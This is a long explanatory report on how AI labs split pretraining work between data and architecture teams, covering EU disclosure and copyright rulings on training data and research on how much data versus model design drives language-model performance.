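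OpenAI divides the work differently. Its Data Understanding team filters, deduplicates and synthesises data, and also handles tokenization, according to *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026), a May posting for a research engineer or research scientist. In OpenAI's *Technical Lead Manager*, systems engineers deliver the finished data to thousands of processors. The company also has a safety team that intervenes during pretraining and midtraining, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, so the data team may not be the only one that influences what a model learns from.

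Both companies have specialised data teams, but some individual jobs combine data work with model design. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* covers architecture, algorithms, data processing and optimizers. Its sample projects include comparing versions of the transformer and preparing large datasets. Even engineers on the Tokens team "touch all parts of our code and infrastructure", according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*.

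OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4 (2023) are older evidence of the same pattern. They list a manager of the dataset team, a lead for sourcing and processing data, and an "Architecture & data lead" with a deputy for the same combined area. At least for that model, OpenAI had a distinct data team and put architecture and data under one person.

Job postings are limited evidence. Companies write them to attract applicants, and these come from only two firms and are mostly undated. They also don't show who prevails when a data researcher and an architecture researcher disagree. But they are enough to rule out the simplest picture, in which one group handles data, another handles models, and nobody does both.

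AI is also taking over some of the work of curation. OpenAI's job posting *RE/RS, Data Understanding (MM)*, which covers images, audio and video, includes using models to automate data preparation. Language models had already done some of the reading for other datasets. One supplied the ratings behind FineWeb-Edu, and others sorted PDFs for Dolma 3. In those cases people still decided what the models should look for. In its May 2026 posting, OpenAI likewise expects the researcher it hires to design data experiments. An AI agent that proposed data recipes, tested them and chose among the results would take over much more of the job.

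### The hand-over

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, describe how work usually passes from one team to the other:

1. The data team prepares several candidate datasets.
2. It trains a small proxy model on each one, with the same hyperparameters every time, and recommends the dataset that gives the best result.
3. The training team takes that dataset and tunes the hyperparameters of the large model to suit it.

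The tuning in the last step can depend directly on the data. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a statistic called the gradient noise scale to help choose the batch size (how much text the network processes between adjustments). The statistic measures how much the adjustments calculated from different samples of text differ, so it varies with the dataset.

In symbols, let L(D, h) be the loss on a fixed test text after training on dataset D with hyperparameters h. The data team picks the dataset with the lowest

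L_small(D, h₀)

where h₀ is the one group of settings that it uses for every candidate. The training team then keeps the winning dataset, D*, and looks for the settings with the lowest

L_large(D*, h)

The company wants the combination of D and h with the lowest L_large(D, h). The hand-over finds it if the same dataset would win at both sizes and when each dataset is trained with its own best settings. Otherwise the data team can recommend the wrong dataset, and the training team never tries the others. Wang and colleagues found such mistakes in small models. They propose a correction to the data team's tests that takes little compute, but think that data and hyperparameters should eventually be optimised together.

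Wang and colleagues all work at universities, so they describe companies from the outside. The job postings partly fit their description. Anthropic's Tokens team optimises data mixes for others to train on. But information there flows both ways, at least between crawling and curation. Anthropic wants its crawler engineers to set up "feedback loops" with the Pretraining and Tokens teams, so that results from evaluating the data influence what the crawler collects next.

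Raffel gives a broader account of the hand-over, naming five camps: architecture, pretraining data, post-training, engineering (making training larger and more efficient), and prompting, whose members treat the finished model as a fixed black box. At many leading companies, he says, the architecture camp decides what to train and how, the engineers provide the infrastructure, the data camp provides the text, and the post-training camp receives the result. Raffel calls this division "attractive and convenient" but thinks it is "likely limiting progress".

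The argument rests on research questions that no single team would naturally take up. One is how to filter pretraining data with post-training in mind. A filter that looks harmless when the data team tests a base model might remove text that would have helped the post-training team later. Raffel also asks whether some kinds of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, are especially suited to a corpus that mixes very different kinds of text. Neither team involved has much reason to pursue this question if the architecture team treats the corpus as fixed and the data team expects an ordinary network.

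These are plausible places for gains to hide, but there are good reasons for companies to divide the work anyway.

Data work and model design require different skills, and few people are expert at both running a web crawler and designing an attention mechanism. Keeping a dataset fixed also makes architecture experiments easier to interpret. In OpenAI's job listing for *Software Engineer, Data Infrastructure*, for example, the duties include making sure that datasets stay "reproducible and unchanged once standardized".

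A training corpus can also be reused across models. The Allen Institute trained models of two sizes on the Dolma 3 corpus, and many other groups train on FineWeb. Curating a new corpus of trillions of tokens for each network would waste much work unless the best text differed greatly between networks. Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked in largely the same order under several model recipes, which supports leaving data decisions to specialists.

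There is a strong case for specialised teams, but a weaker one for isolating them from each other. The data group could resolve most of Raffel's complaint by testing its candidates on something close to the final model and learning what happened after the hand-over. Whether the remaining loss justifies full joint design depends on how strongly data and model interact.

### The standing of data work

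Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google (2021) interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They worked in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as health care, farming and wildlife conservation. The paper's title, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, comes from something a practitioner told the researchers.

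Sambasivan and colleagues studied what they called data cascades, early problems with data that cause further problems, often long afterwards. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Many of the causes were social. Practitioners got recognition for new models, while the people who collected and documented data often got little credit or training. Field workers sometimes had to collect data on top of their ordinary duties, without learning what it was for.

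Most of these projects were very different from building a modern language model. They often had too little data, and their builders had to gather it from clinics or farms, whereas the makers of Dolma 3 had enough to discard most of theirs. The percentages therefore don't apply to pretraining. The complaint about status might still apply, and pay is one way to check it.

| Job | Advertised annual salary |
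|---|---|
| OpenAI: researcher or engineer, Data Understanding | $445,000–$555,000 |
| Anthropic: manager, Tokens | $425,000–$560,000 |
| Anthropic: researcher or engineer, Tokens | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic: pre-training engineer, covering architecture and data | $340,000–$425,000 |
| Anthropic: engineer, Data Ingestion | $320,000–$405,000 |
| Anthropic: engineer, tokenization | $320,000–$405,000 |
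| OpenAI: engineer, data infrastructure | $250,000–$380,000 |
| Anthropic: manager, data operations | $250,000–$365,000 |

The companies offering the top jobs in this table clearly pay well for people who can choose a model's training data, so it would be hard to call those jobs low-status. Anthropic's range for researchers on the Tokens team even starts and ends higher than its range for the pre-training role that includes architecture. The comparison is rough, because the postings come from different times, the jobs differ in seniority, and OpenAI and Anthropic both offer equity on top of salary. The table also has no pure architecture job to compare with.

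The language of job advertisements has changed too. In an earlier version of *Research Manager, Tokens*, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that of AI's three ingredients, compute, algorithms and data, outsiders often gave data the least attention, though it could matter as much as either of the others. By May 2026 OpenAI was asking applicants to treat data quality and curation as "core research problems".

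Some of the old hierarchy remains below the research jobs. OpenAI's infrastructure posting describes part of the engineers' work as "foundational (if not glamorous)", and its maximum salary is below the minimum for data researchers. Some of that gap reflects the difference between engineering and research. The table also leaves out the contract workers who write and grade examples, and a data researcher's high salary in San Francisco is no evidence about them. The split that Sambasivan and colleagues described between model work and data work may partly have become a split within data work, between those who design the recipe and those who carry it out.

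Credit is harder to assess than pay. Open projects publish their data work in detail, and corpora such as FineWeb have their own papers, so their makers can build a reputation on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, named its data annotators in the report on its V3 model (2024), under a separate heading from the researchers and engineers. Other companies keep their data recipes secret, which suggests how valuable the recipes are to them. A data researcher at one of these companies may earn half a million dollars a year and have no published work to show for it.

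### Whose writing counts as good?

A data team's decisions also affect people who will never hear of the team. A quality filter learns from examples of good text written by particular groups of people.

Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* They rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favoured web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. These articles suited the study well because the writers were all students writing for the same kind of publication, and the researchers could use each school's location to compare the filter's scores with facts about the surrounding area.

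The filter was more likely to give high scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. This is harder to defend because Gururangan and colleagues found that its scores did not correspond to factual reliability in news or to literary acclaim.

The study is limited because it describes neighbourhoods rather than individual students and covers one style of filter in one country. The researchers also didn't test whether the preferred articles make a better language model. A developer could reply that the filter should keep whatever raises benchmark scores, since that is its only job. That reply has some force, but someone still has to make a social judgment in choosing the benchmarks. A benchmark made of exam questions will favour a different corpus from one that tests whether a model understands how people in a small town write.

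Newer filters, such as those used to build DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, were trained on different examples, so the bias that Gururangan and colleagues measured may have shrunk, grown or shifted to other groups. A curator could find out by running the new filters on the same newspapers.

### Who answers for the data?

In the European Union, the company that provides a model has to account publicly for its training data, even if others collected it. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary must cover all stages of training, name the large public datasets used, describe the provider's crawlers, and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped.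 Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

Much of what a data team decides can stay secret. The provider doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and it reports the size of its data only within very broad ranges. The Commission protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as commercially sensitive. A publisher could learn from a summary that a company had scraped its site, but not whether a filter later removed most of the pages or whether the best ones appeared seven times in the training data.

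The rule can also leave gaps between companies. If a firm modifies someone else's model so much that it becomes the provider of a new one, it has to report only the data it used for the modification. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, published a summary for its Bielik model, a modified version of a model from the French company Mistral. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no such summary from Mistral, nor any from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

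Blankvoort and colleagues did find four explicit summaries, from Hugging Face, SpeakLeash, the Swiss AI Initiative and the image company Bria AI, and graded them on up to 242 points. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The researchers also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, though they weren't sure that Microsoft meant it as the required summary. It scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Where the official form asks about public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

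At the time, providers faced little immediate risk over the missing summaries. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Then, on 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect models and restrict their sale, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

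Copyright law can assign responsibility differently. In a German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that made a dataset of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions. The case concerns pictures, but the legal issue also matters for text. According to a court press release translated by the picture-industry association CEPIC (*German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case*, 2026), LAION started from an existing list of image addresses and descriptions, downloaded the pictures in 2021, and used software to check whether each description fitted. It discarded the poor matches and published links to the rest. One of the pictures it downloaded was Kneschke's, from an agency whose website prohibited automated access.

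Kneschke lost in Hamburg in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. German law permits copying for text and data mining, which means automated analysis to obtain information, unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable form. The appeal court ruled that checking a picture against its description was already such an analysis, so it didn't matter whether training a model on the dataset later would also qualify. In effect, the court judged a step of data curation separately from model training. It also held that Kneschke had not shown that the agency's prohibition, written in ordinary language, was machine-readable in 2021.

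The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht also reasoned, according to its press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), that making the dataset counted as scientific research even though commercial companies could use it. A company that builds a private corpus to sell a model would find it much harder to rely on this reasoning.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the case for 3 September 2026. A few days after that date, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges were poised to refer the dispute to the EU's highest court. They will announce their decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

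Another German court has made the boundary between dataset and model even more important. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which represents songwriters and composers. According to an editorial summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the data-mining exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not those made while training the model. On that view, a data team could assemble a corpus lawfully and the training team could still infringe copyright by training on it. That ruling is also under appeal.

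Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, later took a more permissive view of training in his opinion of 3 November 2026 on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he thinks the exception normally covers training as well, if the developer had lawful access to the works and did not take them from obvious pirate sites. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

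## With the data held fixed, what does a change of architecture alter?

James Betker argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that the choice of architecture hardly affects the result once the dataset is fixed. Betker, who had trained a great many generative models in almost a year at OpenAI, wrote that nearly all models with enough parameters, trained for long enough on the same dataset, converge "to the same point". In his view, the architecture, hyperparameters and optimizer only determine how efficiently a model uses compute to approximate the dataset, and a name like ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

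The post is a few paragraphs long and contains no measurements. Its examples come from image generators, where Betker saw very different networks produce the same pictures. Betker also doesn't specify what "the same point" covers. It could mean that two architectures trained on the same data behave identically on every input, or only that they reach similar average performance. The second could be true without the first, just as two students can get the same exam mark by answering different questions correctly. Neither interpretation covers how much compute each architecture needs to get there, which may be most of what a lab wants to know.

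### How similar are the predictions?

Transformers draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. A recurrent network instead processes one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size running summary, called its state. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, and RWKV are modern versions of the recurrent design.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models on the same web text in the same order. They then compared the log-probabilities the models gave to tens of thousands of words in new sentences. From training step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the correlation was at least 0.93, even between models with different architectures. *Towards Universality* (2024) gives some evidence that Mamba and RWKV models also learn many of the same internal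 features as a transformer.

Part of this striking agreement is easy to achieve. After 80 training steps, a model has learned little beyond which words are common, so any two models will give "the" a higher probability than "thorax". Michaelov and colleagues found that three simple measures (a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context) explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The test words also came from single sentences, so predicting them never required information from far back in a text. All 18 models were small, with 130 to 169 million parameters.

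### Loss on one dataset against loss on another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the weak reading in *LLMs on the Line*. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). They trained their own Llama models (transformers) and Mamba models, and added GPT, Llama and Mamba models released by other groups. The models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, C4 and several versions of the Pile.

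For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. If we plot the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, each checkpoint is a point, and a model in training moves down and to the left. The points follow a curve called a shifted power law:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses a model trained on that corpus could reach on the text and on the test. The law is "shifted" because it relates the distances from these lowest losses, not the losses themselves. K and κ are fitted numbers. If κ is 1, every reduction in text loss brings a proportional reduction in test loss. If κ is above 1, an early reduction in text loss lowers test loss more than a later one of the same size.

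Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, retrained from scratch and checked where the new points fell. If the new points fall on the old curve, a given loss on text still goes with the same loss on the tests, though the change may have made the model learn faster or slower. If they fall on a new curve, the same loss on text now goes with a higher or lower loss on the tests.

Changing the architecture shifted the models' curve very little, and changing the tokenizer usually had little effect. Model size, learning rate, learning-rate schedule and context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) had almost no effect. Changing the corpus moved the models onto a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly.

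The table gives losses for their models of about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. PIQA tests practical knowledge of the physical world. The average covers these four tests and a harder version of ARC.

| Training corpus | Architecture | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | ARC-Easy | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
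| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 | 6.07 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 4.68 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 4.04 |

Switching the training data from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers the average test loss by 0.87 for Mamba and 0.74 for Llama. Switching between Mamba and Llama changes it by only 0.03 when both are trained on C4 and 0.16 when both are trained on FineWeb-Edu. Models trained on C4 and on the Pile lie on different curves. The four models in those rows have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, but the two trained on C4 do better on HellaSwag and PIQA and worse on MMLU than the two trained on the Pile, whatever their architecture.

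The match between architectures isn't perfect, though. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both have a loss of 2.90 on that corpus, but on ARC-Easy Mamba's loss is 5.27 and Llama's is 5.73. A slightly smaller pair shows a similar gap (5.42 against 5.78), so the difference probably isn't just noise.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to curate data for performance on tasks and to choose the architecture for training efficiency. Under this division of labour, the data team would determine how well a model with a given loss performs on tasks, and the architecture team would find the most efficient way to train a model to that loss.

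There are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The models they trained themselves were small, and the benchmarks consist of short questions, which rarely require a network to search a long text. The architectures were mostly standard. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think it "hard to argue" that other designs would behave very differently, but mention two possible exceptions. Some released Llama models fell off the expected curve, perhaps because they used weight tying, in which the same parameters read input tokens and predict output tokens. They also cite earlier work on stacking, in which a network starts shallow and gains layers during training, each initialized as a copy of an existing layer. Stacking changed how loss translated into accuracy on tasks.

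Newer designs have added to the exceptions. A looped network passes text through the same layers several times, so it does more computation without adding parameters. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) notes that models of this general kind often perform well on tasks despite a higher loss.

The curves also leave out compute. Suppose one architecture needs ten times as much compute as another to reach a loss of 2.90. If both then do equally well on the tests, they lie on the same curve, and this method shows no difference between them, even though the extra compute would matter to any lab.

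### Copying and recall

Recurrent networks are attractive for long texts because their state stays the same size. A transformer has to store something for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. But Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a fixed-size state limits how long a text a network can copy accurately.

Suppose a network must read a random string of L tokens, from a vocabulary of D tokens, and then repeat it. Once a recurrent network has read the string, everything it writes depends on its state. If the state can take S different values, the network can write at most S different answers. But there are D^L possible strings, so

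probability of an error ≥ 1 − S/D^L

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 15.6 bits, so the state has room for roughly 2,000 random tokens, and no training data can raise that limit. A transformer can avoid this problem by finding the previous occurrence of the last few tokens and writing the token that came next.

The gap also appears in ordinary language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same dataset, the Pile, with the same tokenizer. Mamba generally had a slightly lower loss. The researchers gave each model a list of invented names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. When the list had 70 entries or more, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

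A full state can't be the whole explanation, because in a related test the larger Mamba models failed to copy passages that their states had enough bits to hold. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) looked for another cause by giving the model the name before the phone book, so that it only had to remember one number. Mamba-2, a later version of the design, still did badly. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of one model with 8 billion parameters on long phone books.

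Yarden and colleagues attribute this to timing. Each Mamba layer has gates that control how much of a token goes into the state, based only on what that layer has already computed about the token. The information that an entry matches the requested name builds up over nearly ten layers, and the gates take several more layers to reflect it. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number have already processed the text. To confirm that the gates were responsible, they took the gate values for the ten digits from a run with the word "target" and inserted them into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the first run.

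Training may be part of the problem too. Jelassi and colleagues trained small recurrent networks specifically on lookup. The networks handled a similar task perfectly, even on inputs longer than those they had trained on, if the item to look up came first.

### Hybrid architectures

A hybrid model combines attention layers, which are good at recall, with recurrent layers, which need little compute. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) at the chip company Nvidia built a hybrid with 8 billion parameters, in which only 4 of the 56 layers used attention. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat a transformer trained on the same data on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast. A version adapted to long texts could find any entry in a phone book of more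 than 150,000 tokens. The hybrids had trouble with three tasks that required answering questions from several documents.

Several companies have since trained large hybrids, including Nvidia (Nemotron-H), Alibaba (Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5) and Moonshot (Kimi Linear). These models differ from their rivals in too many ways to isolate the effect of architecture. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made a much closer comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 with a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet, and trained the resulting model with almost the same data and settings.

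The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on Common Crawl text with 35% fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. This mostly supports Betker's view of architecture as a way to use compute efficiently. But if the hybrid had only learned faster, the two savings should have been about equal. The larger saving on MMLU suggests that the hybrid also got somewhat better benchmark results at the same loss.

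The effect varied by subject. After the main training phase, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but behind in code (17.1 to 19.6). After midtraining it led in all five groups of tests, although the midtraining data had also changed slightly. In tests on documents of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 when both were adapted to long texts by the same method. With another method the hybrid reached 85.0. On documents of 4,000 tokens the transformer led, 95.8 to 92.8. The layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced could attend to only about the previous 4,000 tokens, so a transformer with full attention throughout might have scored higher at 64,000.

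They also trained smaller transformers and hybrids, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data and fitted the standard scaling law to each architecture. With the exponents α and β both set to 0.22, the constant B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The differences in A and E were not clear enough to draw conclusions from.

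B belongs to the data term of the law, B/D^β, and yet it changed when only the architecture did. To make that term as small as the hybrid's, the transformer would need more tokens by a factor of

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

The number of tokens a lab needs depends on the network it intends to train. Predictions for large models are less certain. At 10^22 operations, Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower, but the confidence interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

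MiniMax, a Chinese company, had worse experiences with cheaper forms of attention. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), an earlier MiniMax hybrid seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, but a larger version was clearly worse at reasoning that takes several steps. For M2, which has 230 billion parameters, the company tested sliding windows, which limit some layers to recent tokens:

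| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with instructions given in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A team that looked only at the first three rows would have thought the designs equivalent. MiniMax kept full attention.

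This result is compatible with the one from Olmo Hybrid, because a sliding window discards old tokens, whereas a recurrent layer keeps a summary of them. MiniMax also made its variants by continuing to train an existing model rather than training each design from scratch, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The company is still pursuing more efficient attention. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that its next model would use a design that takes less compute than comparing every token with every other.

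### Experts, loops and stable training

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the subnetworks, or experts, so builders can make the model much larger without greatly increasing the computation per token. The way they divide the parameters among experts can also affect performance. In one MiniMax experiment, two models had the same number of parameters, used 2 billion of them per token, and trained on 500 billion tokens. Splitting the 32 experts in each layer into 128 smaller ones raised the MATH score from 19.6 to 24.1, but the MMLU score only from 39.8 to 40.2.

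Looping can be combined with experts. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) estimates that experts let a model match the overall performance of one with about three times as many active parameters, and that looping lets it match the reasoning performance of one with about twice as many total parameters. Since the benefits differ somewhat, the best choice depends on what the model is for and on whether memory or computation is scarcer.

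An architecture also has to train reliably. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports that an earlier looped design, LoopFormer, was unstable across different numbers of loops and even random seeds. Jelassi and colleagues wanted to compare models of about 160 million parameters, but the largest LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) they managed to train had about 40 million. Betker's claim concerns models that have trained successfully for long enough, which is much harder to achieve with some designs than with others.

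### Does equal average loss hide different abilities?

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on the same mix of data. By the later stages of training, the transformer and the recurrent network had about the same average loss. Li and Merrill then split the tokens into groups.

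One group contained tokens that completed a five-token sequence from earlier in the text, so a model could predict them by copying. The recurrent network's loss on this group was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of either model with attention, which means that the models with attention typically gave the correct token a probability 11 to 22 percent higher. Another group contained mostly nouns, verbs and similar words that did not repeat an earlier sequence, and the recurrent network predicted these better than the transformer did. The two differences roughly cancelled out in the average.

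The 7-billion-parameter Olmo models show a similar pattern. The hybrid's advantage was largest on words that carry content and almost disappeared on long repeated passages. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at keeping track of which person or thing had which property, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. These results count heavily against the strong reading of Betker's claim, at least for models of this size and amount of training. They are compatible with the weak reading, since the averages were close.

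Mixture-of-experts models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many such models on one corpus of 125 billion tokens. When they added experts without increasing the number used per token, training loss kept falling and scores on trivia and common-sense questions kept rising, but scores on school mathematics problems sometimes fell. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token were better at mathematics. Neither later reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answer time removed the pattern.

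Adding experts also leaves fewer training tokens per parameter, so the network isn't solely responsible here. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per parameter, while memory for facts improved with more parameters. For many other tasks, pretraining loss is a better guide. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that performance on many tasks, including tests of world knowledge, closely followed this loss regardless of how many experts were active.

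A defender of the strong reading could reply that none of these models trained for long enough. Waleffe and colleagues trained a transformer and a purely recurrent Mamba-2 model on two amounts of data, which partly tests this objection. The average in the table covers five standard tests, and the models saw five worked examples before each MMLU question.

| | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
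| Average without MMLU, 1.1 trillion tokens | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| MMLU, 1.1 trillion tokens | 46.3 | 29.2 |
| Average without MMLU, 3.5 trillion tokens | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| MMLU, 3.5 trillion tokens | 50.1 | 48.7 |

The 17-point gap on MMLU shrank to less than 2 points, as Betker would have predicted. But Mamba-2 still did poorly at looking up phone numbers after the longer run. Betker's condition that a model have "enough weights" helps a little, since a bigger recurrent network can have a bigger state. But any state will be too small for some texts, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the text.

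## When both are changed, which contributes more, and do the gains add up?

To compare how much data and model design contribute, researchers have to vary both. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open model recipe and one public corpus, then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and corpora. They found that better corpora had made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient.

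The model recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They differ in architecture, optimizer, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is Ultra-FineWeb, filtered from far larger web crawls with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model. Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than by loss.

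### How to read a compute multiplier off two curves

Suppose a lab trains several models with its old recipe, each with a different amount of compute, and plots their scores against compute. It then does the same with the new recipe. To compare the two curves, it picks a score and finds the compute at which each curve reaches it:

compute multiplier = C_old / C_new

If the old recipe needs 10^19 operations to score 45 and the new one needs 2 × 10^18, the multiplier is 5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as shifting the curve to the left. The multiplier is the horizontal distance between the curves (on a logarithmic scale), not the number of extra points the new recipe scores at the same compute.

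Small errors in the scores can cause large errors in the multiplier. If ten times as much compute raises the score by only 5 points, misjudging a score by 1 point changes the multiplier by a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. Patel and Han acknowledge that their benchmark scores are noisier than loss would have been.

The relation between score and compute also explains why gains that add up in one unit multiply in another. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

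score = a + b log C

and a recipe with multiplier m adds b log m points. Two recipes with multipliers m₁ and m₂ add b log m₁ + b log m₂ points, which equals b log(m₁m₂). On this assumption, independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 combine into a gain of about 44.

A single multiplier describes the whole comparison only if the curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the multiplier grows with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design has a multiplier of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. Both figures would be correct, but a lab that knew only the first might drop the design.

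### What the figures of 12.0 and 3.7 measure

At a budget of 10^19 operations, Patel and Han report a gain of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from model recipes. Spread evenly over six years, that is about 1.5 times a year from data and 1.24 times a year from model recipes. They divide the first multiplier by the second and describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from models. Since multipliers compound, it makes more sense to compare their logarithms. By that measure, data contributed 1.9 times as much as model recipes, or about two-thirds of the combined gain.

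These models were tiny. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 100,000 times as much compute.

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for bigger models. In a small model, poor text takes up capacity that good text could have used, while a big model may have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it many times. This problem is worse for the leading commercial models, which Patel and Han say may train on up to 100 times as many tokens as is optimal for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

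There is also a reason to expect the opposite. A run of 5.8 billion tokens can use OpenWebText without repetition, but a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, like the larger Olmo 3's, would have to go through it about 600 times. Small experiments therefore capture almost none of the benefit of newer corpora being bigger, and it isn't clear whether 12.0 is too high or too low for a large model.

The choice of tests probably favours data over architecture. The benchmarks are easy questions in English, similar to those that quality filters have helped with most. They barely test copying, recall and the use of long documents, where architectures differ. Measuring benchmark scores rather than loss probably also favours data, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that, at a given loss, changing the corpus alters scores on such tests but changing the architecture hardly does.

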